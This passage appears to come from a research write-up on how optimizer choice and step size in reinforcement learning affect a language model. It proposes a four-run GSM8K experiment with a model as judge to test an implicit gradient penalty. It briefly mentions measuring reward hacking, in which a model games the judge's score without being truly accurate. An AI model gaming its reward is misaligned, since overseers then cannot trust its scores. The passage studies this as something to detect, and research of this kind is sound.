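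In reinforcement learning, large differences in the parameters can leave test scores almost unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics with AdamW and with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). AdamW noticeably changed about 9% of the parameters and SGD about 0.01%, partly because rounding wiped out SGD's smallest updates. The average scores were 55.6% with AdamW and 55.8% with SGD. Zhao and colleagues likewise found comparable mathematics scores with AdamW and Muon. These tests measured correct answers, so the models might still differ in ways the tests did not cover.

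### Testing for an implicit effect on behaviour

None of these experiments compares a change in behaviour with the predicted implicit term. The comparison would be easier with plain stochastic gradient descent, because its correction is much simpler than Adam's. Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent reached similar rewards at h = 0.1 and h = 1, but training crashed at h = 10. The model writes fresh answers at every step, which resembles sampling with replacement, so the predicted penalty is about (h/4)‖∇E‖².

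The test could use the GSM8K task with a model as judge, where true accuracy is known, and compare four kinds of run from the same starting model:

| Run | Step size | Number of steps | Explicit term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | n | none |
| B | 0.1 | 10n | none |
| C | 0.1 | 10n | add 0.225‖∇E‖² |
| D | 1 | n | subtract 0.225‖∇E‖² |

The coefficient 0.225 is the difference between the two implicit penalties, (1 − 0.1)/4, so the researchers would not tune it. Runs B and C would need batches a tenth of the size to keep the noise comparable. The program should estimate the two factors of H∇E from separate samples, since otherwise it would also penalise the noise. All runs would have to stay well below their stability limits, and if h = 1 were too large, both step sizes could be reduced.

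The runs should then be compared on true accuracy and signs of reward hacking at equal judge scores, over several random starts. If A and B differed by more than runs from different random starts do, C behaved like A, and D behaved like B, that would be strong evidence that the implicit penalty had changed the model's behaviour. If C's parameters moved closer to A's but all four runs behaved alike, the penalty would have changed the path the parameters took but not the model's behaviour. If A and B behaved differently but C still behaved like B, the cause would more likely be some other effect of large steps.
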